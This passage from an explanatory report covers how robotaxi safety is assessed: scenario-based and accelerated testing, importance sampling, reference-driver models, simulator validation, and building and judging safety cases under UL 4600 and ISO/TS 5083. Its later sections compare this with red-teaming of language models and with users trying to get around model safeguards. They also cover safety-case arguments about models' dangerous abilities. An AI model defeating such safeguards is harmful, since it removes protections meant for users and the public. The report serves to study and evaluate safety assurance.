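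Waymo's researchers reply that a safety assessment can consider both averages and single events. Favarò and colleagues propose twelve criteria for approving a new release. One compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark, while others cover interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, traffic rules, severe crashes and cars that block traffic. These criteria answer much of the objection, since a robotaxi that ran red lights should do badly on traffic rules even if its average collision rate was excellent.

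Koopman and Favarò and colleagues still disagree about how firm the limits are. Koopman wants every requirement met. Favarò and colleagues assess the criteria as a set, publish no numerical targets and rely on qualitative analysis for pedestrians and cyclists. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the invented robotaxi, with 25% more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, would be approved under their criteria.

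A different reply is that waiting for perfection also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen discuss a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argued for deploying automated vehicles once they are about 10% safer than human drivers. The reply is correct if the improvement is real. But by the RAND formula, demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles, so nobody could know in time that the vehicles had met the condition. The argument is much stronger for a system whose advantage is large enough to measure.

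Koopman's approach also makes safety harder to prove statistically. Pedestrians account for about 19% of American road deaths, so showing that a fleet kills them at no higher a rate than human drivers do would take roughly 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. For smaller groups, such as children near schools, the required mileage is impractically large. Assessors therefore have to look at dangerous behaviour that occurs more often than deaths, such as passing too close to a cyclist or entering a crossing on red. One clear recording of a robotaxi running a red light is enough to start looking for the cause, long before anyone could detect a change in the death rate.

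## Testing with scenarios and simulation

Most test miles contain nothing dangerous, so an assessor learns little from them. Scenario-based testing skips most of these miles. Engineers collect situations that could lead to a crash, work out how often each one occurs, and run the system through thousands of versions of them, mostly in simulation. If the frequencies and the simulator are accurate, the results give an estimate of the crash rate that would otherwise take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

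### From traffic data to test cases

A scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic, such as another car pulling into the lane ahead. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how people drive and how often each situation comes up. Crash records show what goes wrong, although police reports contain little detail about the seconds before the impact. Hazard analysis adds situations that nobody has recorded, and the operational design domain (ODD) determines which scenarios matter for a particular vehicle.

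*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo adapted its test scenarios when it expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco. Its engineers kept the scenarios that occur in both places and measured how the traffic differed. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the engineers added tests in which somebody suddenly steps out of a crowd. They also added a test in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

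No organisation can record every kind of road, so some share their data. Op den Camp and de Gelder list several scenario databases, including Safety Pool, StreetWise and ADScene, and describe European projects that are building a single point of access to such databases.

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | Another car cuts in ahead of the robotaxi |
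| Logical | Parameters with ranges, and ideally how often each value occurs | Gap of 5 to 60 m, closing speed of 0 to 15 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap of 12 m, closing speed of 8 m/s |

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. The logical level lets engineers generate cases that nobody has recorded, but it simplifies the traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, simulated events from German motorways twice, once with the recorded movements and once with movements described by a few parameters. When they treated a lane change as instantaneous, many runs failed that should have passed, because the simulated car had less time to react. When a car ahead braked, simulations using the parameters in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, missed many failures that occurred with the recorded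 movements. Adding parameters can reduce such errors, but engineers then need more data to estimate how often the parameter values occur and more tests to cover their combinations.

### One cut-in, from parameters to a crash rate

Suppose a slower car moves into the robotaxi's lane at a gap *g*. The robotaxi is closing on it at a speed *w* and takes a time *t* to begin braking. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the robotaxi avoids it by braking at

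*b* = *w*²/(2(*g* − *wt*))

or harder. With a closing speed of 8 m/s and a delay of half a second, a gap of 12 metres requires braking at 4 m/s². A gap of 8 metres requires emergency braking at 8 m/s². At 6 metres the answer is 16 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two parameters. It takes 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and grades the possible cases by comparing the braking each one requires with how hard human drivers brake.

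The next table does something similar with invented figures. It assumes about 2 million cut-ins per 100 million miles.

| Braking required | Cut-ins per 100 million miles | Chance of a crash in simulation | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 m/s² | 1,900,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 |
| 2 to 4 m/s² | 95,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1.9 |
| 4 to 8 m/s² | 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 10 |
| Over 8 m/s² | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |

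The total is about 22 crashes per 100 million miles. If one in 20 of them seriously injures someone, cut-ins cause about 1.1 serious injuries over that distance. The assessor repeats the calculation for the other scenarios in the ODD and adds up the results.

The first row contains 95% of the cut-ins, so even a small chance of a crash there matters. If that chance were one in 100,000, the total would nearly double, to 41. Testing only difficult cases would not reveal this, and ruling it out takes a lot of simulation. By the zero-event calculation described earlier, supporting a claim of one in 10 million takes about 30 million runs without a crash.

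### Importance sampling

Drawing cut-ins at their natural frequencies would waste most of the simulations. Out of 100,000 runs, only about 250 would require braking at 4 to 8 m/s², and on average those would produce half a crash. With importance sampling, the tester draws the dangerous cases more often and then corrects for having done so:

*P* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *P* is the chance of a crash per cut-in, *n* is the number of runs and *x*ᵢ is the concrete scenario in run *i*. *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The scenario has natural probability *p*, and the tester draws it with probability *q*. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of the run.

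Suppose the tester devotes half of the 100,000 runs to cut-ins that require 4 to 8 m/s². These make up 0.25% of natural cut-ins, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.0025/0.5, or 0.005. The 50,000 runs produce about 100 crashes, which adds 100 × 0.005/100,000 to *P*, or five in a million. Over 2 million cut-ins, that is 10 crashes, as in the table, but the estimate is now based on about 100 simulated crashes instead of half a crash.

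The method gives the right answer on average only if *q* is above zero wherever a crash is possible. Even then, the estimate can be unstable. If the tester uses 10% of the runs for the easiest cut-ins, each of those runs has a weight of 9.5, and a single crash among them would add 190 crashes per 100 million miles to the estimate. An assessor should therefore ask how many crashes an estimate is based on and whether a few of them account for most of it.

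### Accelerated testing since 2023

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a vehicle to choose when to make a dangerous move. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving, which makes this hard to learn, so they removed the harmless moments from the training data. On a simulated two-lane highway, testing in natural traffic took 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while their method took about 91,000, or roughly 2,100 times fewer.

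Feng and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for natural traffic, a speed-up of around 100,000 times. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in their simulated natural traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, the estimates will be wrong. They varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out conditions such as weather.

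A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested a newer version of Autoware in two ways. The first resembled a driving test with 14 skills, of which Autoware passed six. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crossing, but away from a crossing it had a collision in 79% of cases. In the second, it drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town among traffic that was sometimes dangerous. After weighting, its estimated crash rate was one every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Commercial robotaxis are probably much better than Autoware, so this result is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

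The laps also revealed failures that nobody had written a scenario for. In a small roundabout, another car edged in, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

The main gap is perception, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users. The crash rate therefore leaves out errors such as mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post. Their method also chooses dangerous moves by estimating when a human driver would crash, and a learned system may fail where a human would not. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) makes the related criticism that accelerated testing methods relying on a simplified stand-in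 for the system are only as good as the stand-in.

### What it means to pass a scenario

Some crashes are unavoidable, so a collision in a test does not prove that the system drove badly. Testers therefore run the same scenario with a reference driver, a simple model of how a good human driver would react. If the model avoids the crash, they expect the system to avoid it too. Regulation 157 uses this approach to decide which collisions are reasonably preventable.

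The result depends heavily on the model. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran four models that are all meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver through the same simulations:

| Reference driver | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Collisions in 4,820 cases of a car braking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Model based on a braking rule in Regulation 157 | 349 | 2,202 |
| "Careful and competent" driver from Regulation 157 | 538 | 1,303 |
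| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 15 |

The researchers shortened the following distance to as little as 0.2 seconds, so these counts are not realistic crash rates. The first two models ignore that the car ahead is slowing down, so they brake too late. A system could hit the car ahead in over a quarter of these cases and still match the "careful and competent" driver. The Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently before an emergency develops, avoids nearly all of the collisions. Regulation 157 now includes it as well, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). An assessor should ask which model a manufacturer used and what the result would be with another.

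Waymo's always attentive reference driver gets the best outcome of braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a human would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the reference driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo also gives it a faster reaction time in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests stricter.

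For its launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. In each group, the system could not have more collisions or more serious-injury events than the reference driver. It could still do worse in individual scenarios if better results elsewhere in the group offset them. Kusano and colleagues report that the system met this standard.

Passing this test shows that the system responds well overall when another road user does something surprising. It doesn't give a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't assign frequencies to its scenarios. It also doesn't cover conflicts that the robotaxi starts, or a second crash caused by its evasive manoeuvre. Waymo assesses many of the remaining risks with other methods, including replaying large amounts of recorded driving with new software.

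### Can the simulator be trusted?

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a track. Waymo does this with about 70 scenarios before each launch, using the same software in both. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track and, in most runs, to place the car level with or ahead of its real position. This rule is sensibly cautious for a pass/fail test. But the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, since crashing into real vehicles would be dangerous. The evidence for the simulator is therefore weaker for the 52% of the 13,000 scenarios that involve conflicts with vehicles.

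The simulated traffic needs checking too. In the town built by Liu and colleagues, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes so that the crashes would match real statistics, so a stronger test would be to predict the crashes in a town whose records they had not used.

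Recorded sensor data avoids some of these problems because the images are real. Developers can replay old drives through new software, but Betschinske and colleagues point out that this stops being valid when the sensors change. Even mounting a camera in a different place can affect what the software detects.

A newer source of test scenes is the world model, a neural network trained on recordings to generate what might happen next, for example as video. Testers can use one to create scenes that are too dangerous to stage, or to show a familiar junction in snow. World models are particularly useful for testing end-to-end systems, which need sensor data rather than a list of objects. Liu and colleagues name Nvidia's Cosmos as a way to extend their own tests to such systems, but say more research is needed before simulation fully matches reality.

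A generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong. A pedestrian may vanish behind a van and never reappear, or a car may brake harder than its tyres allow. Testers also struggle to estimate how often a generated scene would occur in real traffic, so they have no *p* for the importance-sampling formula. For now, generated scenes are better suited to finding failures than to estimating crash rates. To estimate a rate, a developer has to tie each scene to a logical scenario with a known frequency.

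Small errors in a simulator can greatly distort the estimated crash rate. In the cut-in with a gap of 8 metres, the robotaxi just avoids a crash by braking at 8 m/s². If the simulator leaves out a tenth of a second of delay, the real car has only 3.2 metres left when it starts to brake and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 8 mph. If this error hides half the crashes in the third row of the table, the true total is 32 crashes per 100 million miles, not 22. Running more simulations would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Importance sampling doesn't correct the error either, because it concentrates the runs on close calls, where a tenth of a second determines whether the cars collide.

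### The scenarios nobody has thought of

The main objection to scenario-based testing is that a database cannot contain scenarios its creators don't know about. Developers can't remove this problem, but they can try to measure it.

Waymo compared its scenario database with what happened during supervised driving. Its engineers reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed after another road user's unexpected move. The database did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for these events, but that doesn't show how many others are missing. An assessor should ask for the same count on a new set of events to see whether the uncovered share has fallen.

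Another approach is to measure how much of a logical scenario the tests cover. In the companion paper on their method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu and colleagues assume that a system which passes one concrete scenario will probably pass similar ones. They count a smaller surrounding area as covered when the case is harder. In their cut-in example, they go further and assume that this area contains no hidden failures. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because Autoware got stuck in the roundabout only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. A test with a slightly different position could have missed the fault.

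Coverage of crash types is easier to calculate. The 14 skills in one driving test correspond to crash types that make up 63.3% of crashes in the surrounding county. However, this figure comes from crashes between human drivers, and a robotaxi may crash in ways that humans rarely do. Coverage can also fall after testing ends, because traffic changes. *CUBICS* (2026) lists changing conditions of use and unknown scenarios among the problems that current methods still handle poorly.

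Testers need both a fixed set of scenarios and an open-ended search. With a fixed set, they can compare one software release with the next, but developers may gradually tune the system to those tests. A search can find new failures, but its results are harder to compare between releases. Testers still need road testing to check both.

### Benchmarks and red teams for language models

Developers of language models use similar tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, much like a scenario database. In red-teaming, people or programs look for ways to make the model misbehave, much as the simulated traffic is trained to make a car crash. Unlike driving scenarios, inputs to language models have no agreed frequency in ordinary use.

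Suppose a red team gets a harmful answer in 30 out of 1,000 attempts. The developer can't convert that 3% into harmful answers per million conversations without knowing how often users try the same things. For ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a road sign in a photo, the developer could estimate that frequency from its logs and then apply importance sampling. The frequency of deliberate misuse is much harder to estimate, because a trick that almost nobody uses today may become common as soon as someone publishes it. Drivers may also learn to push in front of cautious robotaxis, but engineers can count cut-ins on the road and update the frequencies.

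## Building and judging a safety case

By this stage the developer has a list of hazards, a limit on acceptable risk and many test results. None of these shows by itself that the vehicle is safe enough to carry passengers, so the developer writes a safety case, which explains how together they support that conclusion and lets somebody else check the reasoning.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to write one, but for ordinary cars they could largely compile it from documents the standard already calls for. Loba and colleagues think this no longer works for automated driving, because a collection of documents doesn't explain why the evidence in it is enough.

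### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the robotaxi can always stop from 50 km/h within 20 metres, and the evidence is a report of 40 successful stops on a dry test track. In the argument, engineers have to explain why 40 stops by one or two cars are evidence about every car in the fleet. When they write this explanation, they will notice that the report doesn't cover wet roads, so they have to narrow the claim or run more tests.

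The arguments in a safety case are usually inductive, which means the evidence makes the conclusion more likely without proving it. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the evidence is accurate and whether it would be enough if it were.

Many developers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the developer splits a goal into smaller ones. Circles contain solutions, which point to the evidence. Other symbols mark the context and the assumptions, and a small diamond marks a goal that is not yet developed.

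### A small safety case

The invented case below is for a robotaxi service in the sample operational design domain (ODD) described earlier. It splits the top claim by source of hazard and follows one branch down to the evidence.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The robotaxi service is acceptably safe. |
| Context | 200 cars with software version 12, in the sample ODD |
| Strategy | Consider each source of hazard: malfunction, insufficient performance, misuse, cyberattack and operational error. |
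| Goal 2 | Insufficient performance causes acceptably few injuries. |
| Strategy | Consider each type of scenario and add up the risks. |
| Goal 3 | Pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles suffer at most 2 serious injuries per 100 million miles. |
| Solution 1 | Driving logs: 200 such encounters per million miles |
| Solution 2 | Simulation report: 7.5 serious injuries per 100,000 encounters |
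| Solution 3 | Track tests that agree with the simulator |
| Assumption | Pedestrians in the new area step out as often as those in the logs. |
| Doubt | The simulator reports a pedestrian as soon as she is visible. Real perception software may take longer at dusk. |

The logs imply 20,000 encounters per 100 million miles. Multiplying these by the injury rate from the simulations gives 1.5 serious injuries, which is below the limit of 2.

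The doubt could overturn this result, so the developer has to investigate it. Suppose engineers replay 600 recorded encounters through version 12 and find that it detects the pedestrian half a second late in 10 of them, all at dusk. If that delay makes a serious injury ten times as likely, the estimate rises to about 1.7. Ten cases are a small sample, however, and the 95% upper bound on the share of late detections is about 17 in 600, which would raise the estimate to 1.9.

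Goal 3 still holds, but only just, and the factor of ten comes from the same simulator that caused the doubt. Reasonable assessors could accept the claim, ask for more replays at dusk, or require the cars to drive more slowly then. The safety case is useful here because it shows where they disagree. Goal 1 also depends on the other branches, so it would be unsupported if the cyberattack branch were left undeveloped.

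Some developers keep the argument that the risk is low separate from the argument that the evidence deserves confidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) reviews several such structures. It criticises existing GSN frameworks for automated vehicles because they don't trace their structure back to requirements, so a reader can't tell why the argument branches as it does.

### What UL 4600 requires

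UL 4600 is the main standard for judging whether a safety case for an autonomous vehicle is complete. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published it for vehicles that no human supervises, and a 2023 update covers autonomous trucks. Engineers still use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the detailed work within the framework that UL 4600 provides.

Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are lists of topics the developer has to consider. The topics might include mud on a sensor or a pedestrian who enters the road unexpectedly. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements may not be sufficient for an acceptable case.

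UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The assessment report describes how far the developer has met the standard, without disclosing the contents of the case. An outsider who learns only that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore doesn't know whether anyone outside the company has checked the evidence.

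The standard also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements that show when a claim may be false. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes SPIs from evidence, which supports a claim and which developers mostly collect before the assessment. Lagging indicators measure harm or something close to it, such as crashes, traffic violations and near misses. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

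In the small case, the share of late detections would be a good leading indicator. If it rose from one in 60 to one in 20 after a software update, the estimate would rise to about 2.2 serious injuries per 100 million miles, and Goal 3 would no longer hold. The operator of a fleet driving a million miles a week could notice the change within weeks, because the fleet has about 200 of these encounters in that time. At that rate, the fleet would have one serious injury of this kind every 46 weeks on average, so noticing the change from injuries alone would take years.

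According to Underwriters Laboratories, UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk. The developer has to choose the acceptance criterion and defend it in the safety case, so two vehicles can both conform to UL 4600 even if one is much more dangerous than the other. The standard also doesn't cover road testing or the ethics of releasing a product.

### What ISO/TS 5083 adds

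ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the work that produces the evidence for a safety case, from defining the driving feature and its risk criteria through design, verification and validation to operation. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) regard the two documents as complementary, with UL 4600 providing the structured argument and ISO/TS 5083 providing the system-level design principles, risk criteria and validation metrics.

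ISO/TS 5083 also covers safety measures outside the driving system, such as training for users, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. These measures matter because a developer may assume in its safety case that a firefighter can quickly get a stopped car moved. An assessor should want evidence for that assumption, given the long hotline waits during the San Francisco blackout.

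The document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when ISO published it in April 2025, including many of the robotaxis now on the road. By December 2025 ISO had listed it for revision, so assessors should check which edition a developer used.

### Waymo's safety case and release criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case but does not present the case itself. The top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into three layers: architectural (the vehicle, its sensors and its computers), behavioural (how it drives) and operational (how the company runs the service). The case covers the whole driverless taxi service, including remote and roadside assistance, so it would include errors such as the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

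Waymo writes its claims in tables instead of drawing them in GSN. For each test method, it makes two supporting claims, namely that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the system meets it. To check such claims, Waymo uses what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment, which works in two directions:

- From the top down, reviewers check whether each criterion makes sense and whether all of them together support the top goal.
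- From the bottom up, they check how rigorously engineers produced the evidence and how much of the risk it covers.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests don't cover conflicts that the robotaxi starts, and they provide weaker evidence about the most severe crashes, so other methods have to fill these gaps.

For each new release, Waymo applies the twelve criteria mentioned earlier. In their 2025 paper on these criteria, Favarò and colleagues explain what several of them involve:

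| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests. Waymo tracks any failure that poses more than a "Very Low" risk. |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and strandings that require staff to retrieve the car |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
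| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injuries, and how often engineers still discover new ones |

Waymo approves releases through its safety framework, which consists of its principles, test methods and decision-making rules. In its safety case, the company argues that applying this framework consistently will lead to acceptably safe releases, rather than arguing directly that a particular release is safe. Waymo therefore doesn't have to rewrite the whole case for every update, but an assessor also needs to see the results for the current release, because a release approved through a good process can still be bad, as Waymo's 2026 recalls showed.

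### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

Wagner and Carlan developed their framework at the safety company Edge Case Research as a template for other companies to adapt. Three branches support its top claim that the driving system is safe enough to operate in its ODD. In "Live It Right", the developer argues that it has a sound safety culture and manages safety well. "Engineer It Right" covers the design and testing of the system, and "Operate It Right" covers how the company finds and handles hazards on the road.

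A developer can't drive far enough before launch to show that its cars have a low death rate. Wagner and Carlan therefore use an approach called positive trust balance, which combines test results, rigorous engineering, safety culture and feedback from the road to support a decision to deploy. The approach is reasonable for a cautious launch with a small fleet. But safety culture is much harder to measure than a crash rate, so a persuasive account of the company's culture shouldn't make up for weak evidence about the car.

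For each hazard, the framework uses a quantitative fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that have to occur together to cause it. In the small case, one path through such a tree would combine 20,000 encounters per 100 million miles, a 1 in 60 chance of late detection, and a 1 in 1,333 chance of serious injury after late detection. This gives 0.25 serious injuries per 100 million miles. The operator can then compare each number with data from the road.

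Wagner and Carlan also want safety cases to be "live", with links from the claims to the latest test results and software that identifies which claims a change may affect. They admit that this will take companies time, and that operators also need a procedure for when an indicator shows that a claim is false. They have published nine levels of the argument but not the templates for the evidence, and the framework doesn't yet include an argument about cybersecurity.

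Other companies divide the argument differently. Uber's self-driving unit published a framework in 2019, and Aurora adopted it after buying the unit. Aurora argues that its vehicle is proficient in normal operation, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Most of the content would fit into either structure, so the headings should matter less to an assessor than whether the safety case addresses every hazard.

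*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a three-stage method for judging a completed or partly completed safety case. Assessors trace the case's argument to safety cases that experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy case, and use a structured process to judge the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to cases from several developers and reports that it let the developers refine their cases during development.

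The trial shows that assessors can use the method on real cases, but not that vehicles with better-rated cases have fewer crashes. Comparing a new case with an older one will also miss any hazard absent from both, so assessors should compare the new case with a fresh hazard analysis as well.

### Patterns for vision-language-action models

A pattern is a reusable piece of argument with gaps for the details of a particular system. Yu and colleagues wrote two for driving models that take spoken or written instructions. A developer uses one to argue that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. In each, the developer splits the claim by situation, such as crossing a junction or changing lanes, because the same instruction may be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

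A trial of the patterns on SimLingo produced a partial safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top goal of the case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The trial shows that engineers can fill in the patterns for an actual model. It includes no new tests of whether SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions, so it doesn't show that the claims in the safety case are true.

In the simulator tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, SimLingo usually collided when pedestrians walked along its lane, which is also evidence against the top goal. A complete case would have to include this result and either answer it or withdraw the goal. Yu and colleagues' procedure looks for evidence for each claim in the system's own documents, where a developer is unlikely to find such a result.

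### Common defects

An assessor who has only a few days for a large safety case can start by looking for these problems.

| Defect | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption | "Weather alerts will arrive before the streets flood." | Evidence for the assumption, and an indicator that shows when it fails |
| Evidence from an older software version | The replays at dusk used version 11, but the fleet runs version 12. | The version number on every report, and a reason why old results still apply |
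| Missing counter-evidence | The case cites 5,000 passed tests and no failed ones. | Failed tests, near misses, complaints and recalls, including those the developer considers resolved |
| Evidence without an argument | A simulation report is the only text under "The car is safe near schools." | A written reason why the report supports the claim |
| Evidence with a shared weakness | The simulations and the replays rely on the same faulty pedestrian labels. | A list of the data and tools behind each result |
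| Missing branch | The case covers driving but not doors or remote assistance. | A comparison of the hazard list with the claims, item by item |
| A promise instead of evidence | "A later update will fix this." | The protection that will be in place on the first day |

The assumption about weather alerts failed for Waymo in Atlanta.

Version numbers need particular care in a live safety case. A link that always leads to the newest test report keeps the case up to date, but someone still has to read each new report because it may no longer support the old claim. Waymo avoids part of this problem in its collision avoidance tests by running the scenarios on a specific candidate release, as Kusano and colleagues describe.

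Wagner and Carlan warn against low initial standards that a developer justifies by promising later updates. They also reject the excuse that a company may neglect well-established functional safety methods because methods for machine learning are still immature.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. As Favarò and colleagues summarised the concern in 2023, developers write the case after the design is finished and include only the favourable parts of the analysis. People who set out to show that a car is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook or explain away contrary evidence.

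In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made.

One way to address this bias is to write the argument while designing the system. Loba and colleagues attribute part of the bias to engineers collecting evidence first, because they then tend to build the argument around whatever they have. They recommend writing a preliminary case based on the requirements, updating it to an interim version after the first design and tests, and then developing an operational version before release. A missing test is easier to notice if the developer has to state early what evidence each claim needs, but the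 same team may still interpret a disappointing result too generously.

Waymo responds by publishing its methods. Outsiders can then criticise the approach before they know the results, and the company finds it harder to quietly change its methods to suit the results. This has limited value because Waymo hasn't published the full case or the numerical targets for its release criteria, so outsiders can't see which unfavourable results it left out.

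Another approach makes doubts a formal part of the case. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or argument might be wrong. The doubt about dusk in the small case is an example. The method also uses confirmation theory to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to driving.

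Passing a test is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably fail it. Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 80% of the time. An assessor who was 50% sure that the system was safe should be only about 54% sure after a pass. If an unsafe system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should make the assessor 95% sure. A long list of passed tests may therefore be weak evidence, and assessors should ask how likely an unsafe system would have been to pass them.

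Looking for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, is the best answer to Leveson's objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, provided that the people looking don't benefit from the launch. UL 4600 doesn't guarantee this, since its independent assessor can be an employee of the developer and mainly checks completeness. A developer could pay outside experts to challenge the case, then publish any doubts that remain unresolved.

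There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners may also be subject to confirmation bias.

### Safety cases for language models

Developers of language models have borrowed the idea, mainly to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues describe three main arguments:

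- The model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, even if it tries or somebody asks it to.
- It has the ability, but safeguards prevent people from using it.
- It has the ability but won't use it to cause harm.

The first is called an inability argument. In the sample case, the top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Experts identify the dangerous abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and the developer provides tests and red-team reports to show that the model has none of them. Users may find ways to improve a model's performance after its release, so the sample case includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompting and for some additional training. If the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

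A safety case for a self-driving vehicle can't rest on an inability argument, which claims that the system is unable to cause harm. A robotaxi has to move at the speed of traffic to be useful, and at that speed it can kill a pedestrian. Limiting what a vehicle can do rules out or reduces only some harms. A shuttle that can't exceed 10 mph is much less likely to kill anyone, and a car that can't leave its mapped zone won't cause a crash on a distant motorway. The vehicle can still cause other harms, so the developer has to show that it keeps those risks under control.

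Safety cases for driving systems resemble the arguments about safeguards that developers need for models such as OpenAI's Astra. The argument is easier to make for a car because pedestrians don't try to defeat its brakes the way some users try to get around a model's safeguards, and engineers can count how often pedestrians step into the road.

Lee and colleagues describe three further difficulties. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they can't derive its hazards from a specification. Many tasks have no agreed correct answers to test against, so developers may have to argue instead that the model is no worse than an existing system that nobody ever certified. If a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, which makes the safety evidence out of date. A robotaxi company that controls its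 own software can avoid this last problem.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that many proposed safety cases for language models adopt the name but not enough of the method. Besides concentrating on the moment of release, some leave out the reasoning that should connect the evidence to the claim. The researchers cite a template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. A simulation report placed under a claim about schools has the same defect. The defect is easy to correct, so it is better evidence about the quality of early examples than about whether safety cases can work for language models.

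They also object to making a separate case for the first phase of training, because decisions made then affect the risks later. And they disagree with the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for models with limited abilities. They argue that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people who develop it. Wagner and Carlan's "Live It Right" branch rests on similar reasoning.

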